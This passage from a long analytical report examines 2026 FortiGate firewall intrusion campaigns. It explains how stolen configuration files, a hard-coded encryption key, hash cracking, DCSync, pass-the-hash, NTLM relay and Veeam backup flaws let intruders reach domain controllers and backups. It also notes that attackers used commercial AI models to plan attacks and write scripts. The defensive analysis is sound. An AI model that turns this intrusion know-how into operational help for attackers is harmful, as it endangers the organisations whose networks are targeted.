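Using Shodan, Beaumont estimated that the affected devices were about half of all internet-facing Fortinet firewalls. That implies a total of about 150,000, which is hard to reconcile with 320,000 targets. The affected devices would be about 23% of those targets. The success rate for password guessing was presumably even lower, because some of the stolen logins came from earlier incidents.

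A working login also does not prove that an intruder went any further. Reuters could not establish how many of the thefts led to intrusions. OffSeq counted 918 organisations with signs of an internal intrusion, about 4% of the domains in the first reports. Diachenko said the attackers had fully compromised at least four organisations, including a Turkish defence contractor from which they took classified documents.

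### Were the stolen passwords factory defaults?

According to The Hacker News (2026), SOCRadar found that 35% of the compromised accounts were generic administrator accounts, 28.3% were built-in Fortinet system accounts and 36.7% were specific to the organisation. SOCRadar took this as a sign that many owners had never renamed default accounts or changed factory passwords.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages make it appear. A username such as "admin" shows that the owner kept a common name, but it doesn't show that the password was a default. The attackers may also have created some of the "system" accounts themselves. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed* partly masks the usernames in its table, but several begin with the same letters as accounts that the attackers added, such as "forticloud-sync" and "Technical_support". If those are the same accounts, the attackers created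 them after getting in, so they aren't evidence about the owner's original password.

The table also probably covers only the first third of the devices SOCRadar eventually found. Its most common username has 6,599 entries, or 21.43% of the total, which implies a total of about 30,800, almost exactly SOCRadar's first count.

Complex passwords failed as well as weak ones, according to Xcitium's *FortiBleed* (2026). A complex password is hard to guess, but it offers no protection if an attacker copies it from an old leak or records it in readable form as it crosses the network.

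### Ranking by revenue and the link to ransomware

The FortiBleed attackers broke in wherever a password worked and then decided which victims were worth more effort. Their programs matched firewalls to companies and sorted the companies by revenue. SOCRadar's *FortiBleed Unmasked* (2026) describes a spreadsheet in which more than 20 people divided up the work. It recorded each target's login, country, estimated revenue and assigned operator, and whether anyone had deployed ransomware. The operators often marked schools, social organisations and hospitals as "not interesting".

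The spreadsheet also shows how often operators' checks succeeded. One operator, "Scrooge", made 4,937 checks and gained administrator access 111 times, or about 2% of the time. Another, "Met", made 1,035 checks and gained access 243 times, or about 23%. SOCRadar describes Met's part of the spreadsheet as a prepared list, so Met may have started with better leads.

Most victims were small or medium-sized businesses with fewer than 500 employees and less than $100 million in annual revenue, according to SC Media's summary of SOCRadar's findings. SOCRadar also reports that companies with more than $1 billion in revenue account for over 20% of the entries, but some of the revenue data are clearly unreliable. SOCRadar's list of the largest victims includes an organisation in Côte d'Ivoire with 100 to 500 employees and $201 billion in revenue. The software may have matched a local branch to its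 parent company's revenue.

SOCRadar first thought the attackers were initial access brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access. In *FortiBleed Unmasked*, it linked them with high confidence to INC and Lynx, two groups that provide ransomware to affiliates who carry out the attacks. The best evidence is a Windows computer belonging to someone called "TOXMAN". TOXMAN used it to open both groups' private management pages and negotiate ransoms, and it had an active connection to one of the main FortiBleed servers.

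SOCRadar also found that three of five victims on another open server, which held INC's ransomware, appeared in FortiBleed's files. This adds little by itself, because if FortiBleed covered roughly half of all exposed Fortinet firewalls, two or three matches among five victims who owned one would be unsurprising.

The FBI and Secret Service describe a similar connection. Markovic (2026) reports in *FortiBleed is still active, with attackers locking admins out of Fortinet firewalls* that the attackers sell access to affiliates of INC/Lynx and a third group, Payload. Greig reports that the people in the spreadsheet had encrypted at least 12 organisations. This number probably comes from the 12 "LOCK" entries that SOCRadar attributes to one operator, so it is a minimum for the people in that file, not a total for everyone who bought access.

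By October the attackers had locked some owners out of their own firewalls. The advisory warned that the attackers sometimes deleted the original accounts or changed their passwords while trying to spread through the network. These owners can't simply install a patch and reset the passwords. The agencies also found that the attackers were still scanning for firewalls and trying logins they had stolen earlier.

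### Did a software flaw contribute?

Fortinet told ITPro in June that the data was probably a "resharing of data from previous incidents" combined with brute-force results. It said the data was unrelated to any current incident or security advisory. In a fuller notice on 19 June, Fortinet blamed weak passwords and missing MFA, according to SC Media.

Hudson Rock objected that the attackers also intercepted and cracked VPN logins, rather than only reusing old passwords. Beaumont noted that many affected devices had fairly recent patches and that the data seemed to come from exported configuration files. These observations show that the campaign was collecting new data, but they do not contradict Fortinet's explanation of how the attackers first logged in, because an attacker who gets in with an old password can then export a new configuration file and record new logins.

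Most security companies agree that the attackers did not need a new flaw. Constantin (2026), in *'FortiBleed'*, reports no sign of one, and Arctic Wolf found that the recovered tools supported credential stuffing, password spraying and offline cracking. Bitdefender adds in its *Technical Advisory* (2026) that no patch closes the exposure. SOCRadar, however, says researchers are still investigating whether CVE-2026-24858, a login bypass that Fortinet disclosed in January 2026, helped in some cases.

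Older flaws very likely contributed indirectly. Earlier attackers had used flaws to collect the FortiGate configurations that leaked in 2025, and the FortiBleed attackers used passwords from earlier Fortinet leaks. Field Effect attributes the stolen credentials to both earlier vulnerabilities and credential harvesting. An owner could have patched such a flaw years ago and still lost control of the firewall in 2026 if nobody had changed the password stolen through it.

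*Fortinet FortiGate Vulnerabilities* (2026), a maritime alert issued by the U.S. Coast Guard and FBI on 4 September, is the main document that points to software flaws rather than passwords. It says state-backed hackers were exploiting FortiGate vulnerabilities at ports and on ships, and it calls this trend FortiBleed. A month later, the FBI and the Secret Service described FortiBleed as a campaign based on reused or leaked credentials. The maritime alert may use the name more broadly, for several groups that attack the same devices. The evidence from the attackers' own servers supports passwords as the main way in, but it cannot rule out that some of the tens of thousands of firewalls were breached through a flaw.

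### Was it the attacker Amazon described?

No known report ties FortiBleed to the attacker in Amazon's report. Both campaigns involved Russian speakers, but so does much cybercrime. Both used the same four ports, which are common on Fortinet devices. If Cyber and Ramen correctly identified the models in the campaign Amazon reported, both also used AI models from Anthropic and DeepSeek, but these are widely available commercial services.

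The software names are also easy to confuse. Team Cymru found CyberStrikeAI on the address that Amazon published, but the FortiBleed attackers used CyberStrike, a separate open-source project.

The dates do not establish a connection either. SOCRadar says that FortiBleed has been active since at least February 2026, which seems to overlap with Amazon's campaign. But the earliest file in SOCRadar's timeline dates from 28 February, ten days after Amazon's campaign ended, and lists login pages for a different manufacturer's VPN. The timeline's first recording of traffic from FortiGates is from 19 May. A shared server, account or encryption key would be much better evidence of a link, and nobody has reported one.

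## From a stolen configuration to the internal network

An attacker who has copied a FortiGate's configuration file can keep using the logins in it even after the owner closes the management page, unless the owner also changes the VPN passwords.

### What the file contains

AWS lists five kinds of information in a FortiGate's configuration file. CyberInsider adds a sixth, the accounts the firewall uses for LDAP, a protocol for looking up users in a directory such as Active Directory.

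| Part of the file | What it gives an intruder |
|---|---|
| SSL-VPN users and passwords | Logins to the internal network, and to other systems if employees reused their passwords |
| Administrators' accounts | The names of the people who run the firewall, and password hashes to guess at |
| Routes and network layout | A list of internal address ranges to scan |
| Firewall rules | Clues to which machines matter and what a VPN user can reach |
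| IPsec settings | The addresses of connected offices, suppliers or clients, and often the key to the connection |
| LDAP accounts | A working account in Active Directory |

The rules are useful to an intruder because administrators tend to give machines descriptive names, and because a rule that lets only two computers reach a server suggests that the server is important. An intruder with full administrative rights can also rewrite the rules. In an intrusion that began in November 2025, an attacker created an account called "support" and added four rules that let it reach every part of the network, according to The Hacker News' *FortiGate Devices Exploited to Breach Networks and Steal Service Account Credentials* (2026).

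The IPsec settings describe permanent connections to other sites. Both ends of a connection often hold the same secret key, so a theft at a branch office can also put head office or a supplier at risk. Help Net Security reported that Kevin Beaumont therefore advised FortiBleed victims to replace the keys at both ends. Amazon does not mention the attacker moving between organisations this way.

The LDAP account may be the most valuable item in the file. A FortiGate can use it to identify the employee behind a connection and the rules that apply to them. Reading the directory takes only modest permissions, but some configuration files also contain accounts with far greater permissions. Truesec's *FortiNet SSO Vulnerability CVE-2025-59718 and CVE-2025-59719 Leading to Full System Compromise* describes an intruder who deployed ransomware using only VPN accounts and a domain administrator's account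 found in a firewall's configuration.

In October 2026, HKCERT, Hong Kong's computer emergency response team, described a collection of FortiGate data that gives an idea of how many secrets these files hold. The collection has more than 100,000 credential and account records, including readable passwords for local users, Active Directory accounts and mail services, according to IntelFusions' *New FortiGate leak data exposes admin and VPN secrets* (2026). Some of the passwords may no longer work, and one firewall can account for many records. Most of the files are dated February 2026, during the campaign Amazon reported, but HKCERT warns that these dates don't show when the theft happened.

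### Hashed and encrypted passwords

*Give Me Your FortiGate Configuration Backup and I Rule Your Network* (cyber.wtf, 2024) shows that a FortiGate's backup is by default a text file that anyone can read, except for the passwords. The firewall protects the passwords in two ways, one of which is much easier for an intruder to defeat.

A hash is the result of a calculation that is impractical to reverse. When an administrator logs in, the firewall hashes the typed password and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who has the hash must guess a password, hash the guess and check whether it matches. Guessing this way will find a common password but probably not a long random one.

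Encryption is reversible, so anyone with the right key can recover the original password, however long or complicated it is.

Netragard's *pillaging fortigate config backups* reports that a FortiGate hashes administrators' passwords but encrypts many other credentials. It can't hash them all because it needs some in their original form. It has to present the LDAP account's password to a domain controller to search Active Directory, and it needs the shared key to open an IPsec connection. It could check most VPN users' passwords against a hash, but some older login methods require the original, and FortiGates have stored VPN users' passwords reversibly too.

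### The fixed key

The encryption protects the passwords only if the key stays secret. In older versions of FortiOS, the FortiGate's operating system, Fortinet had built one fixed key into the software. Anyone who extracted the key from one copy of the software could decrypt passwords from other customers' configuration files.

Fortinet published an advisory about this flaw, CVE-2019-6693, in November 2019, titled *Use of a hard-coded cryptographic key to cipher sensitive data*. The flaw affects FortiOS 6.2.0, versions 6.0.0 to 6.0.6, and 5.6.10 and earlier. The fixed key protects every encrypted credential in the configuration except the administrator's password. The examples in NIST's *CVE-2019-6693* are users' passwords, private-key passphrases, and the password that links two firewalls working as a pair.

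Fortinet's remedy was an optional setting, available from versions 5.6.11, 6.0.7 and 6.2.1, that let an administrator choose a private password that the firewall would use to encrypt these secrets. The setting was off by default, so an owner could install the update and still have a configuration file that a thief could decrypt. Netragard also describes a fixed key as the default.

Administrators had some reasons to leave the option off. Fortinet says it could cause faults on paired or centrally managed firewalls until later updates fixed the problem. According to its product documentation, restoring the configuration on another FortiGate also requires the same private key, so an administrator who loses the key may be unable to use the backup in an emergency.

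Fortinet also advises customers to put a password on every backup. The password protects a file that someone emails to a colleague or posts on a support forum, but it does little against an intruder with an administrator's login, who can export a new backup without one. Even a private key has limits. CERT.at (2026), Austria's national computer emergency response team, says only that it helps with "buying time" to change the passwords after a leak.

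On 25 June 2025, more than five and a half years after Fortinet's advisory, CISA added CVE-2019-6693 to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The entry, as reproduced in the GCVE vulnerability database, also records the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns.

Amazon's report says that VPN users' passwords were recoverable and that the attacker had Python scripts, written with AI, to decrypt the stolen configurations. The report does not mention the fixed key, but it is the most likely explanation for both. Whether using the key counts as exploiting a vulnerability depends on the definition.

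### The change to administrators' hashes

That problem never affected administrators' passwords, but older FortiGates hashed them with SHA-256, a general-purpose function that runs fast enough to let an attacker test guesses quickly. They also added a salt, a random value mixed into each password so that a thief can't look it up in a ready-made table. In early 2025, Fortinet switched to PBKDF2, which slows guessing by repeating the calculation many times for each guess, according to Help Net Security.

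The difference is easy to estimate. Suppose a graphics card can compute 10 billion SHA-256 hashes a second, a realistic speed for a fast one. Trying all 209 billion passwords of eight lower-case letters would take it:

209 billion ÷ 10 billion per second ≈ 21 seconds

The same search through the firewall's login page would take more than 130,000 years. If PBKDF2 repeats the calculation 10,000 times (an illustrative figure), the 21-second search would take about 58 hours. The FortiBleed attackers had 45 graphics processors, which at this speed could finish it in about 77 minutes. A single card would still need only about a second to try the million most likely passwords, so the change does not protect a common password.

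Updating the firewall does not convert the old hashes. The firewall doesn't store the administrators' actual passwords, so it can compute a new hash only when someone types the password in. According to an article on longform.social, each old hash therefore stays in place until that administrator next logs in. A former employee's account, or one kept for emergencies, could have an old hash for years.

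In the campaign Amazon reported, the administrators' password hashes probably mattered less than the encrypted passwords, because the attacker already had one working administrator login on each firewall. Cracking the other hashes would mainly have helped if that login had limited rights or if an administrator used the same password elsewhere.

### From the VPN to the domain controllers

Once the attacker had connected to a victim's VPN, a custom program read the internal address ranges from the VPN's routing table and sorted the networks by size. It then used gogo, an open-source scanner, to find out which services were running on each machine. The program identified domain controllers and machines that offered SMB, Windows' file-sharing protocol. Finally, it used Nuclei, another open-source scanner, to check internal web services for known flaws, and produced a prioritized list of targets.

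Domain controllers are usually easy to find. Every Windows computer in the organisation must be able to locate one when an employee logs in, so controllers respond on a recognisable set of ports. Firewall rules can block VPN users from most of the network, but many employees working from home also need to reach a controller.

The attacker still needed an account with enough authority to get the password hashes. CyberInsider reports that the attacker used BloodHound, an open-source program that maps which accounts and groups in Active Directory control which others. An intruder can sometimes use this map to find a chain of permissions from an ordinary employee's account to an administrator's.

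The route was much shorter in at least one case, where AWS reports that the attacker had the domain administrator's password in plaintext. Amazon's analysts could not tell whether someone had reused the password on the FortiGate, so that it came from the stolen configuration, or whether it was simply weak.

### Why a domain controller hands over password hashes

Most organisations have at least two domain controllers, so that employees can still log in if one fails. All the controllers need the same accounts and password hashes. When an employee changes a password on one controller, the others get the new hash through replication, in which one controller requests data from another and the other sends it.

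The controller that receives the request checks whether the requesting account has replication rights, but not whether the request comes from a real domain controller. Domain administrators have these rights by default, and an organisation may also have given them to other accounts, such as one that synchronises passwords with a cloud service.

In a DCSync attack, an intruder with such an account sends a replication request from an ordinary computer, and the controller replies with the hashes. The intruder doesn't have to install anything on the controller or find a flaw in it. An organisation can't switch replication off without breaking logins, so defenders limit how many accounts have these rights and watch for requests from machines that aren't controllers. AWS recommends monitoring for unexpected replication requests.

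The attacker planned to use Mimikatz, a well-known program for extracting Windows credentials, for DCSync. AWS confirms that the attacker obtained complete credential databases from some victims.

Intruders can also copy the database file directly from a domain controller, which leaves more traces there than DCSync does. The Hacker News reports that the security company SentinelOne investigated a FortiGate intrusion in late January 2026 in which attackers used malware to copy the file. SentinelOne saw no sign that the attackers used the stolen credentials before the victim contained the intrusion.

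### How a hash can replace a password

On most websites, an attacker can't log in with a stolen password hash. The site hashes whatever the visitor types, so entering the hash produces a hash of the hash, which doesn't match the stored one.

NTLM, an older Windows login protocol that many networks still accept, works differently. The server sends the user's computer a random number *c*, called a challenge. The computer combines it with the password hash *h* and returns the result:

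reply = F(*h*, *c*)

The server, usually with a domain controller's help, makes the same calculation and lets the user in if the results match. The user's computer uses the password only to calculate *h*. An intruder who already has *h* can therefore send the correct reply without knowing the password, a technique called pass-the-hash. A 30-character random password protects against this no better than a short one.

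Pass-the-hash works only if the machine accepts a login based on the hash and the account has rights on that machine. A VPN or web page that asks for a typed password normally won't accept the hash, so the intruder would have to crack it first. Cracking is often feasible because Windows does not salt these hashes. Employees with the same password therefore have the same hash, and one correct guess exposes all of them.

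AWS says the attacker also tried pass-the-ticket and NTLM relay. Kerberos, Windows' newer login system, gives users a temporary ticket when they log in. In a pass-the-ticket attack, the intruder steals that ticket and uses it before it expires. In an NTLM relay, the intruder tricks a computer into logging in to a machine they control, then forwards the challenge and the reply between that computer and a real server. The intruder needs neither the password nor the hash. An organisation can block relays on file-sharing connections by requiring SMB signing, because each message must then carry proof that the sender knows the session's secret key.

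Amazon reports that most lateral movement came after the attacker had taken over Active Directory. In many intrusions, the attacker moves from machine to machine first, looking for an administrator's login that will give access to the domain controller. Taking over Active Directory first makes sense if the configuration file or a weak password had already given the attacker a powerful account.

### The industrial gas company

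The best-documented intrusion in the campaign was at an industrial gas company in the Asia-Pacific region. The details come from the exposed server that Cyber and Ramen analysed. CyberInsider describes the main steps, and *Hackers Pipeline FortiGate Attacks with DeepSeek and Claude; OpenClaw Compromises 30,000 Instances*, from Black & White Path, adds the number of VPN accounts and the later targets.

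| Step | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The attacker used a read-only administrator account, "Technical_support", on a FortiGate-40F | Reported as fact, but the account's origin is unknown |
| The attacker copied the full configuration, with 50 VPN accounts and the LDAP settings | Reported as fact |
| The attacker decrypted the stored passwords with two Python scripts based on CVE-2019-6693 | Inferred: both accounts say "likely" |
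| The attacker had valid Active Directory credentials | Reported as fact |
| The attacker entered through the VPN, scanned the network and passed the results to the AI models | Reported as fact |
| The attacker tried NTLM relay and went after storage and backup servers that did not use SMB signing | Reported as attempts, with no result given |

The 40F is a small model that companies often install in branch offices. The read-only account could copy the configuration, which was all the attacker needed from the firewall. It couldn't change any settings, so the login probably looked fairly harmless to whoever set it up.

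"Technical_support" may have been a genuine account for the company's technicians or an outside contractor. It may also have been left over from an earlier break-in, since the FortiBleed attackers later planted accounts with the same name on other firewalls. Creating an account requires more than read-only access, so an intruder who made this one must have had a more powerful login at the time. The shared name isn't enough to connect the two campaigns, because it is an obvious choice for anyone who wants an account to look routine.

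The researcher's inference about decryption is plausible because the attacker had encrypted passwords, scripts for decrypting them and, afterwards, working credentials. But the attacker may have guessed the Active Directory password or found it in an older leak. A log of the scripts' output for this file would show whether they recovered the password.

Similar cases support the inference. In an intrusion that SentinelOne investigated in February 2026, an attacker logged in to Active Directory as "fortidcagent", a service account, using its plaintext password. The FortiGate's configuration file contained that password in encrypted form, and SentinelOne concluded that the attacker had probably decrypted it. The attacker then added unauthorised computers to the victim's network, and defenders noticed only when those computers began scanning the network.

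The Russian-speaking attacker whom Group-IB investigated used a similar approach against an organisation in Romania. According to IntelFusions, the attacker extracted ten readable VPN passwords from a stolen configuration of 14,528 lines. The recorded commands show that the attacker later tried to connect to the organisation's VPN and scanned its internal network.

None of the reports says that the attacker took the gas company's complete password database. CyberInsider mentions full databases of hashes "in confirmed cases" but does not name the victims, so it is unclear whether the gas company was one of them.

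### How many organisations lost their password databases

Amazon says the attacker compromised Active Directory at "multiple organizations", which could mean as few as two. Black & White Path and Ampcus Cyber report the same three confirmed intrusions. Black & White Path also reports signs of reconnaissance against targets in Korea, Egypt, Vietnam and Kenya.

Some articles kept Amazon's wording, including The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Threat Actor Compromises 600+ FortiGate Devices in 55 Countries* (2026), but others made the campaign sound larger. Intelligibberish's *A Low-Skill Hacker Used AI to Breach 600 Firewalls in 5 Weeks* (2026) changed the 600 devices to "600+ organizations", although Amazon had found groups of firewalls that each apparently belonged to a single owner. VPNCentral's *AI-Powered Attacks Hit FortiGate VPNs Using DeepSeek and Claude Automation* reported that the attacker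 had breached more than 2,500 devices, but that is the number of devices on the work list.

Williams (2026) wrote in *AI Autopsy* about the compromise of "hundreds of enterprise networks". This is defensible if a network counts as compromised when an intruder controls its firewall, since 600 devices could easily belong to several hundred organisations. It would mislead readers who took it to mean that the attacker reached the domain controllers in hundreds of networks.

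The number of stolen databases is probably much lower than 600, because the attacker also needed a working VPN login, a route to a domain controller and an account with replication rights. If the attacker got each of these half the time, 600 firewalls would lead to 75 stolen databases. If the attacker got each one time in five, there would be about five.

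## Why Veeam backup servers were a target

Inside the victims' networks, the attacker specifically targeted servers running Veeam Backup & Replication. Companies use this program to back up, restore and replicate data on physical machines, virtual machines and cloud services (Paganini, *Veeam fixed a critical flaw in Veeam Backup & Replication software*, 2024).

### Why a backup server holds so many passwords

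A backup program has to read everything it copies, so it needs a login for each system it protects. Many companies run most of their servers as virtual machines, several of which share one physical computer and are managed by a program called a hypervisor. Veeam works with the hypervisors Hyper-V, Nutanix AHV and vSphere, according to SecurityWeek's *Serious Vulnerability Patched in Veeam Data Backup Solution*. Someone with an administrator's login for one of these can control every virtual server that runs on it. If that login exists only on the hypervisor, an intruder won't find it among the password hashes from Active Directory.

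Backups usually run at night, with nobody there to type a password, so Veeam has to store passwords in a form it can recover. A FortiGate can't hash the password of its LDAP account for the same reason. Veeam encrypts the passwords in a configuration database, but an intruder who controls the server can usually decrypt them.

AWS gives two reasons why attackers value these servers. They typically hold powerful credentials, and an attacker who controls them can destroy the victim's means of recovery before deploying ransomware. An intruder can steal the passwords without changing anything, and backups will still run as usual. To prevent recovery, however, the intruder has to cause damage. Hendrik de Bruin, a consultant at the security company Check Point, told ITWeb that attackers encrypt or delete backups, or corrupt the catalogues needed to restore from them. Someone who only wants passwords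 has no reason to do this, and might reveal the intrusion by trying.

The backups are also worth stealing because they can contain a domain controller's password database and the files from a file server. Rishi Kaushal, chief information officer at the security company Entrust, told Williams that ransomware operators also collect encrypted backups to decrypt later with quantum computers. That seems an unlikely motive for this attacker, who moved on from networks that took too long to enter.

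### Scripts, decryption tools and exploits

According to AWS, the attacker's tools for Veeam included scripts in PowerShell (Windows' built-in language for administrators) and compiled programs for decrypting passwords. The attacker also tried to exploit known vulnerabilities in Veeam.

These tools suit different levels of access. An extraction script is useful to someone who already has administrator rights on the Veeam server, and a decryption program to someone who has also obtained the encrypted passwords. An exploit is useful to someone who can reach the server but has no login for it.

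An attacker who has taken over Active Directory often doesn't need an exploit to get into the Veeam server, because a domain administrator normally has administrator rights on any server in the company's Windows domain. The scripts may therefore have been more useful than the exploits at the organisations whose password databases the attacker had already copied.

The attacker's interest in backups went beyond Veeam. Ampcus Cyber reports that Claude's coding agent listed both Veeam servers and QNAP devices as targets. Many smaller companies use QNAP's network storage devices for backups. The attacker's notes also included CVE-2019-7192, a flaw in a photo application on those devices. VPNCentral's *Hackers Use AI Services to Hack 600+ FortiGate Devices* wrongly lists it as a flaw in FortiOS.

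### CVE-2023-27532: passwords without a login

In vulnerable versions of Veeam Backup & Replication, a network service lets anyone who can reach it request the encrypted credentials in the configuration database, without checking who they are. Veeam published its advisory on 7 March 2023 and rated the flaw 7.5 out of 10, or "high", according to StorageNewsletter's *Veeam Security Advisory*.

That score reflects only the direct effect, the disclosure of data, and not what an intruder can do with a stolen administrator's password. *High Vulnerability in Veeam Backup & Replication* (2023), from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, warns that the flaw may lead to access to the machines that run the backups. The intruder receives the credentials in encrypted form, which may be one reason the attacker kept decryption tools.

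To exploit the Veeam flaw, an attacker must already be inside the network perimeter around the backup system, according to the entry from CISA's list of exploited flaws reproduced in CIRCL's *CVE-2023-27532*. This requirement usually protects a server that isn't exposed to the internet. But in this campaign the attacker had stolen VPN logins, and some of those accounts could probably reach the backup server.

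### CVE-2024-40711: control of the whole server

The second flaw is more serious because it lets someone without a login run their own programs on the Veeam server. Veeam (2024) disclosed it on 4 September 2024 and credited Florian Hauser of the security company CODE WHITE with reporting it. It affects build 12.1.2.172 and all earlier builds of version 12. CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in Veeam* (2024) advised users to install version 12.2.0.334 as soon as possible.

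Veeam first rated this flaw "high", then raised the score to 9.8, or "critical", within days. According to Rapid7's *Multiple Vulnerabilities in Veeam Backup & Replication* (2024), the new score confirmed that an attacker needs no account. An intruder could use the flaw to read the stored passwords and delete any backups the server has permission to delete.

When the campaign began in January 2026, fixes for the two flaws had been available for about 34 months and 16 months. Old flaws can remain useful to attackers because some owners don't install updates. Veeam warns that attackers study each new patch to find out what it fixes, then look for customers who haven't installed the patch.

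Ransomware groups had used both flaws before. CISA added CVE-2023-27532 to its list in August 2023, and the entry records the flaw's use in ransomware campaigns. The ransomware group Akira exploited either flaw on unpatched Veeam servers, according to TechRadar's *Akira ransomware is now targeting Nutanix VMs*, which summarises an advisory by US agencies and their partners. According to the advisory, published by the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2025), Akira has attacked businesses and critical infrastructure in North America, Europe and Australia since March 2023. In a notice about the advisory, CISA urged organisations to patch VPN products and backup servers in particular.

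None of this connects the FortiGate attacker to Akira. Anyone looking for a way into a Veeam server would quickly find these two flaws, either on their own or by asking a language model.

### Did any of the attacks on Veeam succeed?

No published account of the campaign reports a successful break-in to a Veeam server, a destroyed backup or deployed ransomware. AWS says that the attacker's notes mentioned both Veeam flaws and that attempts at anything beyond the simplest attacks largely failed. CyberInsider mentions scripts for extracting credentials and "known vulnerability checks", which only test whether an attack might work, but it reports no results from either.

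The attacker may still have gotten passwords from a Veeam server even though the exploits failed, because someone with a domain administrator's account could have logged in normally and run an extraction script. AWS says the attacker was "deploying" these tools, which suggests use on victims' machines, but it doesn't say what the attacker recovered. A file of decrypted Veeam passwords on the exposed server would be good evidence of success, but nobody has reported one.

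Some press accounts expressed more confidence than Amazon that the attackers were preparing to deploy ransomware. Amazon called the targeting of backups "a potential precursor to ransomware deployment" and "consistent with pre-ransomware operations". The Hacker News changed this to "likely in a lead-up to ransomware deployment". SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of FortiGate Firewalls Hacked in AI-Powered Attacks* said that the attackers probably meant to extract credentials and destroy backups in preparation for ransomware. Amazon had made the more general point that control of a backup server makes it possible to destroy backups.

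TechCentral.ie reported that AI had helped the attacker "attempt to infect backup systems". Amazon described attempts to extract passwords and exploit flaws, but not to infect backups. Readers could easily take "infect" to mean that the attacker had tried to run ransomware on those systems.

### How often ransomware attackers go for backups

The usual figures for attacks on backups are between 89% and 96%, but they come mostly from companies that sell protection against such attacks.

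The most recent figure comes from Geetoo's *A ransomware attack doesn’t start with encryption. It starts with wiping backups*, which reports that attackers had targeted the backups of 89% of the organisations that suffered a ransomware attack, and that 69% of organisations had suffered one. Both numbers probably come from Veeam's own survey, since Tech Edition's *Veeam report reveals nearly 70% of organisations still targeted by ransomware* (2025) gives almost the same share of organisations attacked. Veeam sells backup software, so it benefits if customers worry about their backups.

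Older figures are still cited. In May 2026, Bocada, which sells software for monitoring backups, opened *In A Ransomware Attack, Your Backups Are The Target* (2026) with a figure of 94% and also gave 96%, from a survey of 1,200 victims. The 94% comes from a survey by Sophos, which sells firewalls and other security products. It is more than two years old. Halcyon, which sells anti-ransomware software, reported it in April 2024 in *Data Backups Targeted in 94% of Ransomware Attacks* (2024).

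All these percentages include failed attempts. They also depend on victims knowing what the intruder tried to do, which they may have learned only from a later investigation. Still, surveys in different years gave similar results, so most ransomware attackers probably do target backups.

The 2024 survey also shows why they bother. Among victims whose backups the attackers had compromised, 67% paid the ransom, compared with 36% of those whose backups were safe. The median payments were $2 million and $1.062 million. Multiplying each payment by the share of victims who paid gives a rough idea of what an attacker could expect from each victim:

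- **Compromised backups:** 0.67 × $2,000,000 = $1,340,000
- **Safe backups:** 0.36 × $1,062,000 ≈ $382,000

The first result is about 3.5 times the second, but the comparison is rough because a median is not an average. Losing the backups also may not have caused the whole difference. An intruder who reaches the backups has often gained control of more of the network, and a company with badly protected backups may have other weaknesses that make recovery harder.

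More recent surveys measure recovery and payment, but they don't separate victims by whether their backups survived. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) draws on 2,158 organisations hit by ransomware in the previous year. Of those whose data was encrypted, 66% restored it from backups, up from 54% a year earlier, and 48% paid the ransom. Respondents could choose both answers, and at least 14% did. A company with working backups may still pay because it can restore only some of its data or because the attackers also stole files. The median payment had fallen to $769,000.

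The research firm Omdia surveyed 700 IT decision-makers in the United States and Europe in February and March 2026 for Object First, which sells backup storage. Only 39% of the organisations hit by ransomware recovered at least three quarters of their data, down from 57%, according to Compare the Cloud's *93% of IT Leaders Say Immutable Backups Are Critical for Ransomware*. This is gloomier than Sophos's findings but doesn't necessarily contradict them, because Sophos asked how victims got data back rather than how much they recovered. More companies may be using backups but recovering less data from them. The two surveys also covered different countries.

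### Was the attacker preparing for ransomware?

The argument that the attacker was preparing for ransomware has several premises, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

1. The attacker deliberately went for backup servers. The evidence for this is strong, since the attacker had several tools made for Veeam.
2. Attackers who plan to use ransomware usually go for backups. The surveys support this well enough.
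3. Intruders with other aims seldom do. No survey tests this, because the surveys cover only ransomware victims.
4. The attacker wanted money. This is likely, but the evidence for it is indirect.

The third premise matters most. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change a probability, shows why:

odds after = odds before × (share of ransomware attackers who go for backups ÷ share of other intruders who do)

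Suppose ransomware initially seems as likely as all other aims combined, and 89% of ransomware attackers target backups. If half of other intruders also target backups, an attempt on them raises the probability of ransomware from 50% to 64%. If only one in ten other intruders does, the probability rises to 90%. The real share is unknown. It could be fairly high among intruders who already have a domain administrator's account, because a backup server is an obvious place to look for more passwords.

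Collecting credentials explains the tools at least as well as ransomware does. The tools Amazon describes extract or decrypt passwords, and Amazon mentions none for deleting backups. The attacker was also trying to get deeper into some networks, and passwords from a Veeam server might have helped. But a ransomware attacker also needs those passwords, to reach as many machines as possible before encrypting them. The tools therefore show that the attacker wanted passwords, but not what the attacker planned to do with them.

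**Selling access.** The attacker may have meant to sell the logins, as the FortiBleed attackers did. Ransomware groups rely heavily on such sellers, according to TechNadu's *Kaspersky 2026 Ransomware Report Details Shifting Threats*, a summary of research by the security company Kaspersky. SpyCloud, which sells data on stolen credentials, found signs that the FortiBleed attackers had also gone beyond the firewall at selected organisations and copied encrypted credentials from Active Directory. Access to a company's backups would presumably raise the price. There is no direct evidence that the attacker in Amazon's report sold access, but a buyer might well deploy ransomware, so the result for the victim could be much the same as if the attacker had done so.

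The attacker may have targeted Veeam servers by following a generic plan, without having decided what to do with the backups. The attacker relied on language models for planning, and Williams reports that the AI-generated plans specifically targeted internal storage and backup systems. Public accounts of ransomware attacks describe this step so often that a model could easily include it in any plan for taking over a company network. VPNCentral's *Amazon Reveals AI-Powered Hacker Breached 600+ FortiGate Firewalls Across 55 Countries* says the attacker's Russian notes also described targeting Veeam. The notes would be better evidence of a human decision if Amazon hadn't found that AI also helped with the operational reports.

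A prompt asking how to stop a company from restoring its data would be strong evidence that the attacker planned extortion, whereas a general request for the next step would reveal very little about the motive. CyberInsider reports that the exposed server held cached prompts, but the public accounts of them don't establish the motive. A copy of a ransomware program would also be strong evidence of planned extortion, but CyberInsider's list of the server's contents doesn't include one.

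Extortion was probably the eventual aim, whether by this attacker or by a buyer, but the evidence that this attacker planned to encrypt the victims' files is weaker. TechNadu reports that some groups now only steal data and threaten to publish it, as the share of victims who pay has fallen to 28%, according to Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. An attacker using that method could want backups for the files in them and have no reason to destroy them. Amazon's "potential precursor" is therefore more accurate than press reports that called ransomware the likely next step.

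### What protected copies can and cannot do

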